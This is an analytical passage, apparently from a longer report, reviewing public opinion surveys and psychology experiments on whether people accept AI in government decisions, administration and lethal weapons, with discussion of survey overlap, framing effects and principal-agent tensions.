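In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in its ninth survey round. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Making AI more accurate would not address this objection, which is about who is entitled to decide.

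Participants also chose how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Just 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so participants were rejecting delegation in general, not only delegation to machines.

The 3.7% who wanted an AI to decide may therefore understate the appeal of an AI ruler. People don't have time to vote on every government decision, which is one reason democracies elect representatives. If they had to choose between an AI and a politician, with no option of deciding for themselves, more than 3.7% would probably pick the AI, since 36.6% in the same round thought that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. But most of that 36.6% did not want an AI to decide.

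CIP recruited these participants online, and 67% of them were under 35. CIP warns that the survey is not a nationally representative opinion poll. If anything, the sample's bias makes the rejection more convincing, because one would expect young people who are comfortable online to be the most enthusiastic.

Europeans made a similar choice about the workplace. For *European Tech Insights 2025*, IE University surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025, and 90.3% preferred "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes" to "an AI boss who is flawless". The share was between 84% and 95% in every country.

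This result may not apply to government, because people deal with a manager every day and may want sympathy and some flexibility, which matter less in whoever sets the tax rate. Some respondents may not have believed the AI would be flawless, and the published results show only the two options, not a middle option such as a human manager who uses AI. The result still weakens a common argument for AI rule, that people would welcome it once it stopped making mistakes. In the same survey, 81% of respondents would not let an AI manage their personal finances, although nearly a third of Estonians would.

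Americans are just as reluctant about decisions that affect one person at a time. For *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a team led by Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in these decisions. People's insistence on a human decision evidently extends well beyond killing.

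The Rutgers survey also found that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Yet 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it.

### Help with information, fraud and routine work

People are much more positive about AI that assists. CIP calls the two possibilities "democratic surrender", where AI takes over part of the decision, and "democratic empowerment", where it explains, translates or summarises and people make the final decision themselves. In the ninth round, 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to take part in it. Many also preferred an AI's help to a person's:

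| Area of decision | Prefer help from AI | Prefer help from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Rules for online content | 40.9% | 22.2% |

CIP develops AI tools for public participation, so it has an interest in finding that people want them. Its distinction is still useful, though some of its own results blur it. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than hold a longer meeting in person. That AI does make decisions, though within rules people have made, and it was nearly nine times as popular as the AI that decides on people's behalf. 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground an AI had identified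 between participants.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that attitudes to assistance and delegation will change over time, and warns that surrender could become the default. For example, a person who lets an AI write their arguments may see little difference in letting it present them too.

Most Americans also accept AI that searches through large amounts of data. In the Pew survey, 70% said it should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims. The same share said so about investigating financial crimes, and 61% about identifying suspects in a crime. These government tasks have serious consequences, since a wrong fraud alert can cost a family its income. People may accept AI in these tasks because they assume an official investigates each alert, but Pew's question did not mention an official.

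Americans also distinguish between assistance and authority when AI is used in decisions about individuals, but they accept assistance less readily in these cases. In the Rutgers survey, only 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and only 26% would let it assist with parole.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asked about trust in governments' use of AI in its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, and the OECD counted a rating of 6 or more as confident. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives the average results across member countries.

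| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% were not confident of any of the six. Respondents were almost evenly split on human oversight, with 37% confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas and 36% not confident. This result is especially relevant because it measures expectations rather than preferences. Many people who want a human in charge of important decisions thus doubt that their government will provide one.

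In an earlier OECD survey, from 2024, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were uncertain. Respondents were closer to tolerating this use of AI than to being enthusiastic about it. In a British experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 49% wanted the government to use less AI and 19% wanted it to use more.

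### Worry about AI risk when pollsters name it

American polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI, which suggests that people are not indifferent to its broader risks. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave such a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents were not simply calling everything on the list important.

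Days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On pace, 47% wanted to slow development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

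Quinnipiac conducted its poll after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised some of these figures. But 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March, so general pessimism about AI predates the autumn.

These polls do not measure opposition to AI in government as directly as Pew's does. AP-NORC's question did not define "human control", and a person could be happy for AI to run most of a ministry as long as the minister can switch it off. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% named humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. Most Americans therefore worry more about people misusing AI, and that fear could coexist with some openness to an AI that replaces bad leaders.

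Many people who worry about AI do not treat it as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity to extinction, but just 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, is too harsh, because people who are struggling with rent or medical bills can care about extinction and still rank it third. The pattern does suggest that people readily express worry about AI but give it little weight when they vote. Worry also differs by party when people are asked how serious the risks are. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call them very serious, compared with only 29% of Republicans.

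### How much acceptance there is, and of what

The table collects the main results, with the questions in shortened form.

| Question | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI control most public policy? | Rasmussen Reports: 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | Oct–Nov 2025 | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Let AI determine people's rights? | Same | Same | 36% support, 56% oppose |
| Let AI control the largest militaries to reduce war deaths? | Same | Same | 35% support, 56% oppose |
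| Replace parliamentary seats with algorithms? | IE University: 11 countries | 2021 | 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons in favour |
| Do you trust your chatbot to act in your best interests? | Tech and Social Cohesion, on CIP's fourth round: 1,052 people, 68 countries | May 2025 | 58% do; 28% trust elected officials |
| Could AI decide better for you than your representatives? | Collective Intelligence Project: 1,103 people, 69 countries | 2026 | 36.6% agree |
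| How should your community make decisions? | Same | Same | 3.7% AI decides; 49.7% AI helps, people decide |
| Should AI decide the rules, if it is more accurate? | Same | Same | 65.8% never |
| What role should AI have in governing the country? | Kennedy and colleagues: 5,023 US adults | June 2025 | 60% none, 23% small, 4% big |
| What role in finding benefit fraud? | Same | Same | 70% at least a small role |
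| Fallible human boss or flawless AI boss? | IE University: 3,010 adults, 10 European countries | Oct 2025 | 90.3% human |
| Let AI make the final call on jobs, loans or parole? | Rutgers: 5,154 US adults | Jul–Aug 2026 | Under 10% |
| How important is it that government keeps AI under human control? | Labow: 2,140 US adults | Sept 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Could future AI threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll: US adults | Sept 2026 | 73% concerned |

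No recent survey here found a majority for putting AI in charge of government. The 51% figure is five years old and concerned seats in a parliament, and the 58% figure measured trust in chatbots. A sizeable minority is open to some AI control, and its size depends on how much power the AI would get and who is asked. Very few people want AI to have the leading role. In two very different surveys, 4% of Americans would give it a big role in governing and 3.7% of CIP's participants want it to decide for their community. A much larger group, between a quarter and two fifths, would give AI a small role, thinks it could outperform today's politicians, or would consider handing over power if AI improved.

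More people accept AI as an assistant. Most Americans would let it look for fraud, and about half of CIP's participants want its help in understanding public issues. But respondents judged each use separately, and no survey measured how they would feel about a government that used AI for all of them at once.

Support for AI in government is also closer to support for AI weapons than it first appeared. In the ITIF poll, 21% of US adults wanted their country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 27% of US adults in a Pew survey said AI should have some role in governing. Both are minority positions, although the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

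## Do the same people hold both views, and how firm is the acceptance?

No published survey appears to have asked the same people both whether a human must decide every killing and whether an AI should run the government, so the evidence that individuals hold both views is indirect. The evidence on how firmly people accept AI in government is better, and it suggests that many would change their minds easily.

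### What two separate polls can establish

If the two polls described one population, at least 20% of it would have to hold both views. In the ITIF poll, 79% of respondents said that a human should always make the final decision to kill. Even if the other 21% all supported AI control of policy, another 20% of the population would have to come from the 79% to make up the 41% who supported it in the Rasmussen Reports poll.

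More generally, if A% of people hold one view and B% hold another, the percentage who hold both is at least A + B − 100, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of A and B. If the views were unrelated, it would be A% of B.

| Views held together | Minimum | If unrelated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must decide on lethal force (79%) and AI should control most policy (41%) | 20% | 32% | 41% |
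| A human must decide on lethal force (79%) and AI should control the largest militaries (35%) | 14% | 28% | 35% |

The overlap is more surprising for the military pair, where at least 14% would give an AI command of the world's largest armies and also want a human to make the final decision on every use of lethal force. Some of them might picture an AI general whose human soldiers decide whether to fire. Others may not have noticed the conflict.

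These numbers are only illustrative, because Rasmussen's was the only poll limited to younger voters. The minimum overlap is particularly sensitive to the share of younger voters who insist on a human decision to kill. It would fall to zero if that share were 59% for AI policymaking, or 65% for AI command of the militaries. Younger people may well be less insistent than older people, as they were in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll on autonomous weapons.

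The two opinions are probably also related. In the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues, people who expected more benefits from AI, including better government planning, also gave autonomous weapons higher ratings. If supporters of AI government are like these people, they are less likely than average to insist that a human make the decision to kill. The overlap would then be smaller than the figures in the table's middle column, though it could still be large.

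Two large majorities, by contrast, must overlap. According to *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable? (2025)*, 71% of Americans believe sentient AIs should be treated with respect, and 85% believe AIs should remain subservient to humans. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 56% hold both views. Such broad support for subservience is also hard to reconcile with much enthusiasm for AI rule, although someone who supports AI rule could think of an AI government as the people's servant.

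### What the same people say about related questions

The nine-country study comes closest to the missing survey. Its respondents rated, from 1 to 7, the statements that machines should never decide on life and death, that AI will help governments plan and manage crises, and that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions.

On average, American respondents agreed strongly with the statement about life and death (6.05), agreed fairly clearly with the one about losing control (5.27) and leaned slightly towards thinking that AI will help governments (4.45). Germans were neutral on whether AI will help governments (4.06), while people in Taiwan were more inclined to think it will (5.05). In all three places, people on average worried about AI taking over decisions at least as much as they expected it to help their government. Expecting AI to help a government plan is also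 very different from wanting it to govern.

These averages also cannot show whether the same people hold both views. An average of 6.05 means that at least 68% of the Americans who answered were above the midpoint of 4, since a larger share at 4 or below would have made the average lower. Similarly, an average of 4.45 only requires 15% to be above the midpoint. These minimums add up to less than 100%, so they do not guarantee that anyone was above the midpoint on both statements. The researchers could find out how many people were by tabulating each person's answers to the two statements, which would require no new interviews.

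In other surveys, some respondents must hold two related views at once. In the Rutgers survey, 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would let it make an unsupervised final decision on hiring, loans or parole. So for each of these decisions, at least 36% of respondents have confidence in AI but would not let it decide unsupervised.

CIP found something similar when it asked about government. Roughly nine in ten or more of those who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives did not choose to let AI decide for their community. They may have thought that deciding for themselves was better still, or that skill at making decisions does not give anyone the right to make them.

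Some people give seemingly contradictory answers even about weapons alone. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be free to decide for themselves, so at least 4% agreed with both. A few may have had a consistent position, such as that humans should normally decide but machines may in an emergency. But the overlap suggests that not every pair of answers reflects a considered philosophy.

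### How the question changes the answer

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and concluded that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Several features of the questions about AI government probably raised the measured level of acceptance.

The preamble to Rasmussen's question may be one reason respondents accepted AI control. Few people have thought about whether an AI should control public policy, so they are likely to answer with whatever is on their minds. The preamble brought to mind dissatisfaction with officials and politicians, and respondents may have used their answer to express it, since doing so had no consequences for them. Nobody seems to have asked the same question without the preamble, so the size of the effect is unknown.

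What AI is compared with affects people's answers even when the question does not mention failure. *World Economic Forum's Would AI be better at governing than politicians? (2019)* reports an older survey in which a quarter of respondents preferred AI to politicians for guiding decisions about governing their country. Diego Rubio, who spoke for the organisation that ran the survey, thought this probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. In the same survey, 70% said that unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good, so the preference for AI may reflect people's opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI.

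People answer differently when the human is a doctor rather than a politician. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. That question let people keep both the human and the AI, which Rasmussen's did not. Still, people seem willing to give up little or no control to a better machine when they trust the human, but may settle for a machine they know little about when they don't.

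Saying that an AI *could* decide better is also different from saying that it *should* have the authority to decide. In CIP's survey, 36.6% said "could", which is a prediction about performance, so reports that treat the figure as support for AI government misread it.

Part of the apparent contradiction could also come from agreement bias, the tendency to say yes when one has no opinion or finds the question confusing. A person inclined to agree will agree both that machines should never decide on life and death and that AI could outperform elected representatives. Pollsters can reduce this bias by making respondents choose between two opposed statements, or by reversing a statement for half the sample.

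### Unreliable answers from young respondents

Some online respondents do not answer sincerely. Many polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up through advertisements or social media and earn small rewards. *Pew Research Center's Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results (2024)* describes "bogus respondents" who rush through such polls for the money. They tend to answer yes and often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because they give whatever identity gets them past the screening questions.

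Pew tested this in 2022 by asking opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no Americans are. Among those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic.

Opt-in polls can also have large errors on serious subjects. In December 2023, one reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% of that age group agreed. The results also differed on a more common view, with 48% of young adults opposing legal abortion in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's.

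This is a reason to be cautious about Rasmussen's results, since its poll was partly online and covered only voters under 40. Support for letting AI determine people's rights, for example, was highest among Hispanic voters, and bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic. But real differences of opinion could produce the same pattern, and Pew notes that opt-in polls can do about as well as traditional ones for some purposes, such as predicting elections.

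If 12% of Rasmussen's sample had chosen "support" without reading the question, support among everyone else would be 33% instead of 41%. For AI command of the militaries, it would be 26% instead of 35%. A substantial minority would still be in support. The 12% comes from the submarine question, and the true share of bogus respondents in Rasmussen's poll could be much lower or higher.

A YouGov poll from July 2026 also suggests that young people's acceptance has limits. Only 22% of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 69% did not. Among all adults, 11% trusted it to. Someone could want an AI to manage the budget without trusting its ethics, but controlling most public policy would involve many ethical decisions.

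Polls on weapons and polls that find little acceptance of AI government can have the same faults. For instance, CIP recruited its mostly young participants online. But the finding that most Americans want AI to have no role in governing comes from Pew's randomly recruited panel, and none of the high figures for acceptance come from a panel recruited that way.

### How settled these opinions are

Even sincere answers may not last. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, according to the Rutgers survey. These shifts largely offset each other, so the overall figure barely moved. A Republican administration took office in between, and people may have been judging the politicians and companies they associate with AI. If so, the next change of government could shift opinion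 again.

Many people also know less about AI than they think. Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Respondents got 48% right on average, about what guessing would produce. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People do not need technical knowledge to have a valid opinion about who should govern them, but a prediction that AI would govern better depends on what AI can do. That prediction is easy to change if it rests on little knowledge.

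Dreksler and colleagues add that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it and what they do. Most survey questions about AI measure only what people think. The researchers also found too few good studies that repeat the same questions over time, which are needed to tell a lasting opinion from a passing one.

### Government by AI as a problem of delegation

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment that tested how easily acceptance of AI in government weakens. The experiment was based on principal-agent theory, which political scientists and economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as a civil servant. The agent usually knows more about the task, which is a good reason to delegate but also makes the agent's work hard to check. An agent with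 different goals can exploit this, for example by doing less work than agreed.

AI systems have no wish to avoid work, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can still make their output depart from what the government wants, and officials may struggle to notice. Principal-agent theory also usually assumes that the principal sets the terms, but a government that buys AI from a company may have to accept the company's. It will have trouble changing them if it has already dismissed the people who used to do the work. In a democracy, the citizens are the ultimate principal, yet they are even further from the system than the officials who bought it.

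From this theory, the researchers derived three tensions:

- **Assessability:** can anyone understand and evaluate how the AI reaches its decisions?
- **Dependency:** could the government take the task back, or has it lost the people and knowledge it would need?
- **Contestability:** can people successfully challenge a wrong decision?

All three become harder to manage as the system becomes more capable. Once it does most of an agency's work better than the staff, the agency has a reason to stop training them, even though people now need to be able to understand and override the system. That need doesn't arise when the system handles only a few simple forms.

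### What the British experiment found

Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a country's government might work, one each on processing tax returns, approving welfare benefits and deciding on bail. For each subject, chance determined which of five versions the participant saw:

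- Humans do the work, with the delays, mistakes or inconsistencies that this involves.
- AI does the work or, for bail, gives the judge a risk score. It is faster, cheaper or more consistent.
- Three further versions repeat the AI's benefits and add a passage about assessability, dependency or contestability.

After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control over its decisions. They also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. The table gives the average responses. Some of these are the average for the human version plus the estimated effect of another version.

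| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading a description of only the benefits raised trust by half a point, though trust remained below the middle of the scale. The same description also increased the feeling of lost control. People can become more trusting of a government that uses AI while feeling that they have less say in what it does, and a poll that measured only trust would miss the second effect.

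The warnings more than cancelled the gain in trust. They also had a much larger effect on perceived control. In the human version, 45.4% of answers were above the middle of the scale for loss of control, compared with 81.6% in the version with the dependency warning. Across the three versions with warnings, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI.

The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who wanted more AI after reading the human version, which could be a coincidence or a misprint. The averages in the table show the same pattern either way. The share who wanted more AI fell to 23% after the benefits-only version, perhaps because the government in that description was already using AI.

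Across the whole experiment, 49% wanted less AI, but 59% of all answers followed a warning. The 49% figure therefore reflects the mixture of texts the researchers chose and does not show what Britons think without prompting.

AI's benefits raised trust most for welfare decisions (by 0.67 points, against 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail), probably because the human version described applicants in urgent need who waited weeks for their money. The dependency and contestability warnings clearly lowered trust for tax and bail, but for welfare the drop below the human version was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem more willing to accept a flawed AI system when the human alternative leaves families without money.

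### How much the warnings prove

Participants liked the systems less after reading about their faults, which is hardly surprising. Wuttke and colleagues argue that this outcome was not obvious, because participants also read about the benefits. But the texts did not give both sides equal weight. The warnings made each description about twice as long or longer, and they used strong language, such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" for the result of the reform in one tax scenario.

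The texts participants read also described a reform that had already gone wrong, rather than one that merely carried risks. In the dependency version for tax, the state has already dismissed many of its auditors, the AI has made systematic errors, and nobody left in the office has the expertise to find the cause. The experiment therefore shows that people turn against AI in government when it fails in these ways, but not that understanding the risk of such failures is enough to turn them against it.

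A fairer test would also describe a human bureaucracy at its worst, at equal length, or explain how the government deals with the risks, for example by keeping enough trained staff to take over and guaranteeing every applicant an appeal to a person. If trust recovered, people would be objecting to how governments use AI, which a government could change.

With these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that acceptance is conditional. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and about 99% of participants could later identify the subject of the text they had read. A pre-test with 301 people confirmed that each warning conveyed the intended worry. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the texts must have caused the differences in the answers.

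Opinion on autonomous weapons also changes with new information, as it did when the Gallup poll mentioned foreign rivals. But most Americans still favoured a treaty against such weapons after hearing the best arguments on both sides. None of the surveys that found support for AI government tested that support in a similar way.

### Failure by success

The researchers warn of "failure by success". In this scenario, a government introduces AI for routine work and the AI performs well. Citizens get their refunds sooner and trust the government more, so the government gives AI more to do and employs fewer people. The problems become visible only later, when an official cannot explain a decision or nobody is left who can correct it. By then the public may feel that it has lost control, partly because of the early success.

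The experiment supports the beginning and end of this account, since benefits raised trust and descriptions of the later problems lowered it. It could not test what happens in between, because participants took a median of six and a half minutes to read about three imaginary governments and answer the questions, while real citizens would live with such a system for years.

During those years, people might never notice the problem. Study participants can be told that the tax office has lost its expertise, but a taxpayer whose refund arrives on time has no way to know. People could also get used to a loss of control that would have shocked them if they had read about it beforehand. Or they could become angrier than any participant did, because being wrongly refused a benefit hurts more than reading about it.

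The Rutgers surveys give a little evidence on the effect of experience. Use of AI tools grew quickly between 2024 and 2026, yet overall confidence in AI barely changed. But choosing to use a chatbot differs from depending on a benefits office that uses AI, so the theory's main prediction is still open.

### What would settle the question

A decisive study would recruit people at random instead of through an opt-in panel, and ask each of them both questions in random order. Both questions would describe an equally capable AI and an equally fallible human. Half the sample would read a reminder about disappointing politicians. Respondents would say whether the AI could decide better and whether it should decide. A question like the one about submarine licences would help identify inattentive respondents.

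Such a study would need roughly 900 respondents for each version of the questions to estimate an overlap of about 30% to within three percentage points. Four versions would require about 3,600 respondents, fewer than Pew interviewed for its survey on the role of AI.

The experiment by Chan and Kurtis on autonomous weapons and AI judges has some of these features. It was designed for about 1,500 US adults and varies whether a human oversees the AI. It also includes a decision about a donation, which gives some evidence of how participants act as well as what they say. But each participant considers only one of the two uses, so the experiment can compare average reactions to them but can't show how many people accept one and reject the other.

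The most informative result would be the share of AI government supporters who insist that a human make any decision to kill. If it were close to the share in the whole population, supporting AI government would have little to do with views on killing, and many people would hold both views simply because nearly everyone dislikes killer robots. If it were much lower, the two polls would mostly have been measuring different people. The researchers should then ask everyone again after a few months, because the overlap means little if people soon change one of the two opinions.

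## Why would a single machine decision alarm people more than a system-wide one?

Psychologists have found several reasons why a machine's decision to kill one person might alarm people more than AI control of a whole institution. Some come from experiments with AI, and others from older research on hazards, illness and charity. Almost none of the experiments varied how many people a decision affects, so most of these reasons explain the contrast only if we make a further assumption.

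The contrast is also a matter of degree, since people in one survey disliked broader uses of AI too, but much less than its use in weapons decisions. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to rate the acceptability of different uses of AI from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Each person rated 12 of 100 uses, so each average comes from only about 70 people. Letting AI decide whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles scored 1.34, and only the same decision about nuclear bombs scored lower (1.31). AI that drafts new political policies scored 2.62, AI that manages electricity and water 3.51, and AI that determines who is eligible for government benefits 3.59. All of these averages are below the midpoint of 4.

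### Moral decisions and the machine's missing mind

People may believe that a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this idea in nine studies, most with a few hundred Americans and Canadians recruited online. In a typical study, each participant read about a decision made by either a human or a machine, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that human or machine to decide.

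In the military scenario, a drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad finds a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire. In one version, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In another, it kills him and slightly injures a few bystanders.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
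| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Drone strike, average of both outcomes | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

People objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well, so fear of mistakes was not their only reason. The gap for parole was as large as the gap for drone strikes, although a parole decision kills nobody directly. The aversion therefore seems to cover moral decisions in general. This makes it hard to use the aversion to explain why people tolerate AI government, which would make many such decisions. It can explain that tolerance only if people don't think of such decisions when they hear a phrase like "public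 policy".

Several other experiments have found a similar aversion. *Hiding Behind Machines* lists some, including a laboratory study by Gogoll and Uhl, in which people hesitated to let an algorithm make decisions that affected someone else. *Robo-investment aversion* extends the idea to investments people consider morally significant.

The evidence that people object because the machine seems to lack a mind is weaker. Participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for its ability to think and 1.20 for its ability to feel, while they rated a human parole committee 3.88 and 3.70. Statistically, such ratings accounted for more than half of the gap between reactions to human and machine decisions for parole, and most of it for the failed drone strike. But in the studies of drones and surgery, participants rated the machine's mind only after judging its decision, so some may have given low ratings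 to justify an objection they already had.

Bigman and Gray also tried to change how much feeling people saw in a machine. Some participants heard HealthComp, a computer system for surgery decisions, say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it deny having any in a flat voice. The expressive version raised ratings of the system's ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of its permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a machine with feelings is also unnerving, which could cancel out the benefit. The change may also have been too small to matter, since 1.95 is still a low rating, or feeling may never have been the main problem.

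A later study, *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found that people generally saw more moral agency in human drivers than in AI. In one experiment, however, the difference was not significant when the human and the AI both chose to save the person inside the car. So how much mind people see in a machine seems to depend partly on what it decides.

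Better performance reduced the aversion only when participants could compare the machine with a doctor. When a doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95%. But when each participant judged only the doctor or only the machine, a higher success rate made no detectable difference. Polls that gave error rates for both soldiers and autonomous weapons might therefore find less opposition.

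### Making moral rules and enforcing them

People are more comfortable with AI that enforces moral rules than with AI that makes them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) described companies that appointed either an AI system or a human executive to make sure their business met ethical standards. In a study of 299 people, where the company was a bank, participants rated the arrangement and their interest in becoming customers 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

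The comparison favoured the AI because participants read that the company paid its executives according to profits, which gave the human a personal reason to break the rules. The researchers did not test a human inspector on a fixed salary, so the result may show only that people prefer an inspector without a bonus.

The most direct test also did not support the researchers' explanation that people trust AI here because it has nothing to gain. In a study of 601 people, some learned that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If motives explained the AI's advantage, it should have shrunk when both had a bad record, but it was 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without. Participants who read about the bad record still suspected the executive more than the AI, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

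A final study compared the two roles directly by asking 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. Participants were more open to AI as an enforcer, but still leaned slightly towards the human in that role.

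Respondents' reasons differed between the two roles. For enforcement, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% for setting the standards. The share who said that moral matters need a human was 33% for enforcement and 52% for setting the standards.

This distinction helps explain tolerance of AI in government better than it explains horror at AI weapons. Much of government looks like applying rules to cases, and someone who distrusts politicians may picture AI as a clerk who can't be bribed. Rasmussen's reminder about disappointing officials would encourage that picture. This explanation also fits CIP's ninth round, where AI that applies existing rules was far more popular than AI that decides on people's behalf. But an AI that controls most public policy would also write the rules, so people who support it because it seems impartial may have misunderstood the proposal.

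### Objective tasks, and what happens after a mistake

People also trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to depend on feeling or intuition. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarised six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. One used online advertisements offering advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the advertisement for the human and 0.5% on the one for the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

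How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. In another experiment, participants relied on an algorithm's stock market forecast nearly twice as much when they were told that numerical indicators drive prices as when they were told that feelings do. This difference disappeared when participants first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. So making an algorithm seem more human helped with stock forecasts, although it had not helped with a decision about a child's surgery.

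If people think of policymaking as data analysis, this mechanism would make them more willing to accept AI government than an AI weapon. But Castelo and colleagues also report that people trust algorithms less when the consequences are serious. Few decisions have more serious consequences than a country's policies, so the same research also gives a reason to expect alarm about AI government.

People do not avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people moved their own estimates further towards advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. This is consistent with the surveys in which people welcome AI as an adviser but not as a decision-maker.

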